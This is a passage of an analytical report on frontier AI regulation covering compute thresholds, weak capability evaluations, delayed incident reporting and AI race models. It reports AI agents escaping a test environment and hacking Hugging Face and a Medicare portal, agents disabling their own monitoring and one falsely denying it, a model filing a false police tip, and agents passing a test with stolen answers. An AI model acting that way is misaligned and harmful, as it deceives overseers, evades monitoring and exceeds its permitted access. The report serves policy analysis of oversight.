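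In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger one, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. This reduced training compute by 20% to 76% in the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos review. They propose lowering the threshold by half for expanded models, or by about four-fifths to be cautious. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind any weights a developer carries over, so the total doesn't restart at zero, but they don't adjust for the faster learning.

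The fourth route is to use more compute on each request after release, rather than more in training, for example by reasoning at greater length or making many attempts and choosing among them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising the compute per request by a factor of 100 to 1,000 can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. They would count this equivalent toward the threshold, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal compute per request would count as 10^26.

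That proposal is the hardest to put into law. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, agrees about the problem but objects that the threshold would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. The same weights could fall under the law only when a customer pays for long reasoning. Ord suggests a second, lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from extra compute per request, though he concedes that this is less clear-cut. Legislators have not adopted either idea. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found nothing about compute used after training in the thresholds of the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order or the emerging British rules.

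### Whether models cluster below the line

Companies respond to thresholds in other laws. In France, many labour rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data from 1995 to 2007 and found more French firms just below 50 employees than a smooth decline with size would predict, then a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, a fairly modest burden that was still enough to keep some firms below 50 employees.

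The largest AI developers have not stayed below the thresholds. At the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP and none was known to exceed 10^26. By December 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put the leading models at about 10^27, well past both thresholds. To stay below 10^26, these companies would have had to give up nine-tenths of their compute, a far greater sacrifice than writing reports.

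Clustering is more plausible among companies a little behind the leaders, and among the smaller models that leading companies sell alongside their best ones. Nobody seems to have published a test for it like the French study, and it would be difficult to do one well. The French economists had data on a whole population of firms, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with a model above 10^24 FLOP. Many compute figures are also outsiders' estimates, and errors of 30% would spread a cluster at 9 × 10^24 FLOP across both sides of the EU threshold.

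A cluster of models just below the threshold wouldn't prove that companies were avoiding it. Companies would make small models without any law, because they are faster and cheaper to run, and better training methods keep reducing the compute they need. But efficiency should shift compute totals down gradually, while avoidance should leave a bulge just below the threshold and a gap above it. If legislators then moved the threshold, the bulge should move too. Even then, distinguishing lawful avoidance from underreporting would take records from outside the company, since a company that exceeded the threshold and declared a lower figure would appear in the same bulge.

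Where the threshold is set affects how many developers have a reason to stay below it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it would burden smaller companies. A lower threshold would cover more companies for which the cost of reporting is large relative to the value of extra compute. In the EU, where the threshold is already 10^25 FLOP, the Commission listed a review of it among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

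### Revenue, and the right to object

California's SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The law counts the combined revenue of all companies under common control, so a group can't avoid these duties by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. Smaller frontier developers still have to report critical safety incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk.

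Revenue is easier to check than compute, because companies keep accounts and file tax returns, but it is a weaker guide to danger. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and sell nothing, and it would not count as large. The classification also lags behind revenue, so a developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would become large only in January 2028. Few companies would turn away customers to stay under the threshold, since growth is worth more to them than the paperwork costs, so the revenue trigger probably misses more developers by accident than through deliberate avoidance. The state's yearly review of its definitions is also supposed to keep the definition of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced" developers.

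The EU has no revenue threshold, and staying below its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives a developer less protection than staying below California's threshold of 10^26. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California's officials can't designate individual models and can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions.

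The EU's flexibility also helps developers. When a developer notifies the European Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, it may argue that the model still lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer and asks for evidence such as achieved or forecast benchmark scores. The developer cannot use safeguards as an argument, because they reduce a risk that the model still poses. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

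The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so this argument becomes easier to make over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2024, but by late 2026 the leading developers had used about fifty times as much compute. A truthful account may well be enough to win the exemption for the 2 × 10^25 FLOP model. A developer with a stronger model gets the same exemption if its test scores are low, and it usually runs the tests itself. The Commission can reverse its decision if it later learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

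## Reporting low through weak tests and favourable readings

An AI developer can put little effort into testing its model and accurately report the low score that results. It doesn't have to falsify anything, as Volkswagen did when it wrote software to cheat on emissions tests.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that fails a task might have completed it with better tools, clearer instructions or more time, so it is safest to treat a score as a lower bound on capability. But a score can overstate capability if the model memorised the answers during training, and solving a practice exercise doesn't show that a model could break into a network that people are defending.

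The number of attempts can change a score a great deal. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − 0.9^n

That gives 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and 81% for sixteen. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives a real example. Google DeepMind at first allowed one attempt per task in its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

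Models also fail tests because they lack a tool, give up early or put the answer in the wrong format, all of which a real user could fix. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. A well-equipped attacker might also fine-tune the model, so Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators may need to do the same and test versions without safety training. Models may also perform differently during testing, which can make even an honest developer's report wrong.

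### Where the developer has discretion

A developer chooses the tests, and each extra test that a model must pass makes a high rating harder to reach. In February 2026, OpenAI assessed the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with competition puzzles, known flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a model must do well on all three before the company considers it High, the rating below Critical. An earlier model missed the rating because it wasn't consistent enough. OpenAI says it set this rule because every severe past attack it studied required all three skills. But the rule is safe only if nobody could do serious damage with a model that fails one of the tests.

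Irregular, an outside security company, got very different results from two sets of tests on GPT-5.3-Codex. The model succeeded in 86% of its attempts at one set of network attacks but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in the other. A developer looking for a low rating could have emphasised the second result. OpenAI published both and rated the model High.

Developers also choose how many attempts a model gets at each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex 16 attempts at each simulated network attack and counted one success as a pass. The model passed 12 of 15 scenarios. OpenAI allowed only one attempt at each of 20 research problems that had delayed its own staff for at least a day, and it used the result, along with another test, to rule out a High rating for AI self-improvement. A single attempt is a fair measure of reliability, but it can understate what a research team could achieve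 by running the model many times and keeping the best answer.

Refusals can lower a score too. Suppose a model refuses to answer 30 of 100 biology questions and answers 49 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 49% if refusals count as failures and 79% if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't lead it to underestimate what the model can do.

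The developer also decides what score counts as dangerous. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a model that scored 71.9%, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of the Midas Project's findings. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could spot the exception only because xAI had published a number, and a vaguer limit would have been easier to satisfy.

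SB 53 may encourage such vagueness, because it requires large developers to follow whatever framework they publish. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the voluntary policy's commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

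Results close to a capability threshold require judgement, and the developer has a stake in the answer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

OpenAI resolved two uncertainties about GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite directions. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for cybersecurity, but rated it High because it couldn't rule that out. It also had no robust test of long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. For this, it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, and concluded that the model lacked the ability.

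Finally, a developer can report results for a model that isn't quite the one people are using. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That is unproven, since longer reasoning can also raise scores. But even if Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, more than doubling the score looks like a material increase in performance.

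### The criticism of 2025 and later reports

Stein-Perlman reviewed the evaluation reports of three companies in 2025 and found that they mostly didn't explain why their results implied safety.

| Model and subject | Company's conclusion | Stein-Perlman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, biology | Close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats, but not there yet | It matched or beat experts on three of four tests, and OpenAI didn't explain why that fell short |
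| Gemini 2.5 Pro, weapons of mass destruction | Does not consistently get users past the key obstacles | Google DeepMind gave results for six multiple-choice tests, with no human comparison |
| Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Below the level that requires stronger safeguards | Anthropic didn't explain most of its thresholds; being weaker than Claude Opus 4 doesn't make a model safe |
| OpenAI Deep Research, hacking | Not successful enough at professional-level puzzles | It solved 70% of them, and OpenAI named no score that would be too high |
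| Google DeepMind's models, hacking | No dangerous capability | The low scores support this, but the company gave no threshold |
| Claude Opus 4, hacking | No dangerous capability | On a key set of tests, Anthropic reported only that it did better than a model that had passed two of three |

This is stronger evidence that companies explained themselves poorly than that their models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, even though its tests were badly wrong. He also describes the examples of weak elicitation as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic study. One reader replied that high thresholds were defensible, since the tests didn't require the long-term memory and continual learning that real work does.

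Later reports address part of the criticism. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI links each hacking test to a skill and explains why earlier models fell short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists the tests behind its High and Critical ratings separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results the company relied on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's strong elicitation in tests of autonomous research and misalignment, but asked the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers.

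### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, whenever OpenAI internally used a model rated High for cybersecurity. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and so had broken the law by not following its own framework.

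In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing process and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding on autonomy.

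Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, as SB 53 would have allowed.

The interpretation matters because OpenAI conceded in the card that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and wouldn't have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. OpenAI therefore argued that the requirement didn't apply, which depended on the model lacking an ability that OpenAI had no robust way to measure. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. According to the card, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making new findings after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks. That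 doesn't prove that the model could work alone for as long, but it makes OpenAI's conclusion less certain.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented these safeguards.

### The complaint about missing risk tiers

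In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI must assign the model a tier from one to three, and the tier determines the safeguards.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Midas Project's second complaint, made in September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI committed at least three violations by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning them tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category.

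OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It could also cite relevant work in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has long sections on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model, including outside tests. But those sections don't give the tier, so an outsider can't tell which safeguards OpenAI had to apply.

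The second allegation looks stronger than the first because anyone can check it by searching a system card for a tier, without judging what a model can do. The fine would still be small for OpenAI, at most $1 million per violation, or $3 million for three.

The attorney general appears to have announced no finding on either complaint. He sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, but the grounds were public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory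 has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

### Making developers defend their assumptions

Both complaints came after the models were already in use. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, and that outside experts then review the justifications. For an existing model, there are three:

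- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task they stand for.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them. If a developer of a high-risk system couldn't defend its assumptions, it would have to stop development.

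Barnett and Thiergart concede that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that act on their own. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore halt much of frontier development, which legislators seem unlikely to accept. Publication and review would be useful even without the halt. OpenAI would have had to explain why TerminalBench, the test of command-line work it used as a substitute, measured GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy well enough. Reviewers could then have challenged the explanation.

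### When it pays not to look

A ban on knowingly false statements gives a developer a reason to avoid learning that its model is dangerous. Suppose a thorough test costs $5 million and has a 40% chance of showing that a model needs $20 million of extra safeguards. Testing properly and acting on the result costs an average of $13 million (5 + 0.4 × 20). A careless test costs almost nothing and finds nothing, and the developer can sincerely report that it knows of no danger. Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer avoided it deliberately.

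California's law is stricter. It doesn't excuse a sincere belief that rests on a careless test, so the developer in the example risks a penalty. If it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught and keeps the savings either way, the penalty must reach $52 million to make the thorough test worthwhile. A single SB 53 fine wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lost customers and a damaged reputation.

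A legal duty to test, such as the EU's, reduces the temptation to skip tests, because skipping a required test is illegal. In California, the duty depends largely on the developer's own framework, so a company that promises fewer tests is required to run fewer. OpenAI benefited in February from lacking a robust autonomy test, though there is no evidence that the gap was deliberate, and the company said it was working to close it.

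Developers sometimes report results that hurt their own interests. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had led it to rate Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. In August, Fortune (2026) had reported a pause in some internal work on Astra and quoted OpenAI on the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stronger safeguards. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so by September a low hacking score would probably have convinced few people.

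## Late and missing incident reports

When a model breaks into another company's systems, the incident shows that it can do so, at least under those conditions. An incident report is therefore also a capability report, and the developer can't understate the capability by choosing a weaker test.

A single incident still needs interpreting. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, taking some 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a summary of the state's complaint. For these agents, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The attack therefore shows what hundreds of unrestricted agents can do together, which is more than one customer could do with the released version.

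Other incidents take little skill. In the same month, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders, which was little harder than filling in a form. The incident revealed a lapse in Anthropic's control of the model but almost nothing about the model's ability. A developer may therefore want to keep an incident quiet because it exposes a dangerous capability, poor supervision or both.

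### Who knew, and when

| Incident in 2026 | Who found it | When the developer knew | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: an OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | OpenAI or outsiders | Apparently after the July attack | Australian government: September |
| July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI also credits its own security team | Disputed | Public: 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
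| July: Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Up to about two months later | Police: about two months after the tip |
| Claude takes unintended actions on other real websites, including US government sites | Anthropic | By early October | Public: 9 October |

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* dates the first escapes from OpenAI's test environment to 9 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

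It is less certain when OpenAI first knew. Its July announcement credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. But the California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd but didn't realise that agents had escaped.

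The answer would matter under a reporting deadline such as California's, which allows 15 days from discovery. A report to the state on 21 July would have been in time if OpenAI discovered nothing before the first reported escape, 12 days earlier on 9 July. But the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escapes in the preceding weeks. If OpenAI had noticed one of those in June, the same report could have been late.

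The details came out slowly. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026). On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter criticising it for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was isolated. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report disclosing that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The public had no system card for that model, so the attack was probably the first evidence outsiders had of what it could do.

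The Australian case involved a longer delay. Information Age (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reported that the government didn't learn of the June breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Bonta seems to mean this breach when he lists foreign databases of health information among the targets that OpenAI and others identified after the Hugging Face attack. If so, OpenAI didn't know about the breach for part of those three months, and has to explain only the delay after it found out.

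Anthropic published its own cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It said that Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, and that the impact was minimal. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police had marked the false homicide tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month. The federal government then demanded immediate reporting, which the Trump administration called "a critical national security obligation", according to NPR's *Why did an Anthropic AI model file a fake homicide report?* (2026). Anthropic had previously reported that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous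 incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).

### What independent investigators could see

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack on its premises. They spent a total of six days there and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

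The investigators, who had seen the redacted material, also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. That statement addresses a weakness in most company reports, whose readers can't tell how much is missing.

Wijk and colleagues' investigation was narrow, though. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although they list their scope as 26 June to 13 July. They studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, so their report is much better evidence about the models than about when OpenAI's staff knew of the problem or whom they told.

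METR has since called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents and test what happens when developers remove parts of that data. Such a search could show whether the Hugging Face attack was a rare event or the first that an outsider noticed.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November rests on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, so he doesn't have to prove that OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to report an incident. His case depends partly on the allegation that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them of strict control and constant oversight during experimental testing, while it removed safeguards and missed warning signs.

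He also writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". News outlets disagree about how many of these cases were already public. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes at least 80 as undisclosed, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports the state's claim that 28 of at least 80 were disclosed. Fortune had counted 19 published cases by 16 October.

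The total is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. Eighty break-ins would be far worse than eighty minor oversteps, and a company that records every overstep will look worse than one that keeps no records. At least one alleged case was serious. Bonta says that OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

Bonta's third complaint is about the investigation itself. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with a subpoena his office served on 30 September, Headwaters Wire reports. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the company handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He accuses it of withholding details about "the full universe of incidents" it knows of.

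OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information. He said OpenAI had also created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. Mills reports that on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The court has not yet decided whether his allegations are true.

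### Which incidents met the legal definition

Probably none of the break-ins was a critical safety incident under California's law. Arnold and Llerena work through the definition for Hugging Face. They rule out the three categories that require serious harm, which leaves deception of the developer. That category has three conditions:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which may count. But they may simply have used every means available without trying to hide it.
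- **The deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** This is arguably true, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability and didn't expect an attack on a real company.
- **The incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

The other incidents seem even further from meeting the definition. A breach of a health database doesn't qualify merely because the data are sensitive. In Philadelphia, the model deceived the police, but the law covers deception of the developer.

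In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The agents were apparently doing ordinary work at the time. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Whether the law required a report would depend on catastrophic risk, which the company is the first to judge.

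The state may need a detailed account to decide whether an incident was reportable, but the company has to provide an account only if the incident was reportable. Arnold and Llerena point out that even a required report needs to contain little more than a date and a brief summary. Officials would also learn little from reports of mass injury that they hadn't already heard.

Other American laws fill only part of the gap. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material to investors, and that every state requires notice of certain breaches of personal data. Neither duty clearly covers alarming behaviour in testing. The laws are therefore weakest when a warning would be most useful, after an incident reveals a new ability but before anyone gets hurt.

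Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security, whether or not they cause harm. They suggest periodic, aggregated reports for less urgent events. If an immediate full report would hinder the response to an event, developers could send a short notice first and a fuller account later. Such broad criteria would produce more reports of trivial events but leave developers fewer excuses for omitting serious ones.

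### The European investigations and the research exemption

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such testing because of an exemption for research (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

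The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI's prototype seems to qualify, since the company never meant to release it. The argument for exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, because OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. It is weaker still for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had been selling since 2025.

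The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI meant to test its agents in isolation, so it could argue it never chose such conditions. The Commission could reply that the agents acted on real systems and affected a real company, whatever OpenAI intended. If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the act would protect least against unreleased models, which may be more capable than anything on sale and run with fewer safeguards.

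### Why the reports were late or missing

Much of the delay probably occurred because OpenAI didn't notice the incident. Bonta says that OpenAI missed signs of escape, and the multistate letter cites a Reuters story whose sources said the company didn't notice the attack for a week. The company may still be at fault for not noticing. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta alleges that OpenAI didn't do the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

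Unclear duties could explain why a company filed no mandatory report. They are a poor excuse for not warning a victim, since OpenAI didn't need an AI law to tell Australia about a breach once it knew. Legal caution is a more plausible explanation for the thin subpoena answers that Bonta describes, because a company expecting a lawsuit has reason to hand over as little as possible, even if the records it withholds contain nothing worse.

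The evidence for deliberate concealment is mixed. OpenAI published a long report on the Hugging Face attack and let outsiders investigate, but the victim had already made the attack public. OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled their own monitoring is better evidence of candour, because no outside victim could have exposed that incident. However, Bonta says the company still refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

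An investigator could use internal records to tell these explanations apart. For each incident, the investigator would need to know when the first alert was raised, when a person read it, when managers learned of the incident, and when the company told the victim and the authorities. If nobody read the alert for two months and the company told the victim the day after someone did, the company had failed to notice the incident. If managers knew in the first week and waited two months, they chose to delay, and their messages might show whether they were unsure of the law, following legal advice or trying to hide what the model could do.

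The full list of more than 80 incidents would provide another test for concealment. If OpenAI withheld mainly minor incidents, it may have been using a sensible threshold for publication. If it published the minor ones and withheld those that revealed the most capability, concealment would be much harder to deny.

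## Hiding progress from rivals and exaggerating it to them

A developer may play down a capability because it worries more about rivals than about regulators. Rivals read public reports too, and might respond to news of a breakthrough by speeding up, copying it, cutting their safety work or giving up.

A rumour alone can make a rival speed up. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. On 1 September 2026, the company set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. A week later, it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

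Developers that are behind may be more tempted to cut safety work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect among people playing a simplified race. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, suggests that a weak state that is behind may avoid using a risky technology unless it catches up.

Whether a developer would rather look weaker or stronger than it is depends on which of these responses it expects.

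### What teams do when they know more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

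A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill affects the result more than cutting corners does.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams choose the same s. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

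s = µ / (en)

If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so the least capable teams take the most risk.

If every team has full information, the risk depends on the capability gap Δ between the top two teams. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. To deter the second team, the leader must therefore keep s at or below Δ/e, so a close race is dangerous even when both teams are highly capable.

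For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is less safe than private knowledge in the first two rows but safer in the last. With private knowledge, when the winner is reckless, both teams are usually weak, and this quickly becomes rare as µ grows. With public knowledge, the teams only need to be close in capability for the winner to be reckless, and this becomes rare more slowly.

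Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by L wins with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−mL))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of winning if m is 2, and more than 99% if m is 10.

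Whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge therefore depends partly on m. When m is low, public knowledge is safer, because cutting corners gains a state little and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to compete. When m is high and the states are bitter rivals, public knowledge can be more dangerous, because two states that see they are close both cut safety to win. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private at an m of about 6. States that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than those that do.

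A regulator deciding whether to publish capability reports would therefore want to know how decisive the AI race is, which nobody seems to have measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Much of frontier AI fits that description, which counts against publishing everything. But both models assume a team either has information or lacks it, so they can't show when a team would reveal what it knows or lie about it.

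### When disclosure makes a rival leave

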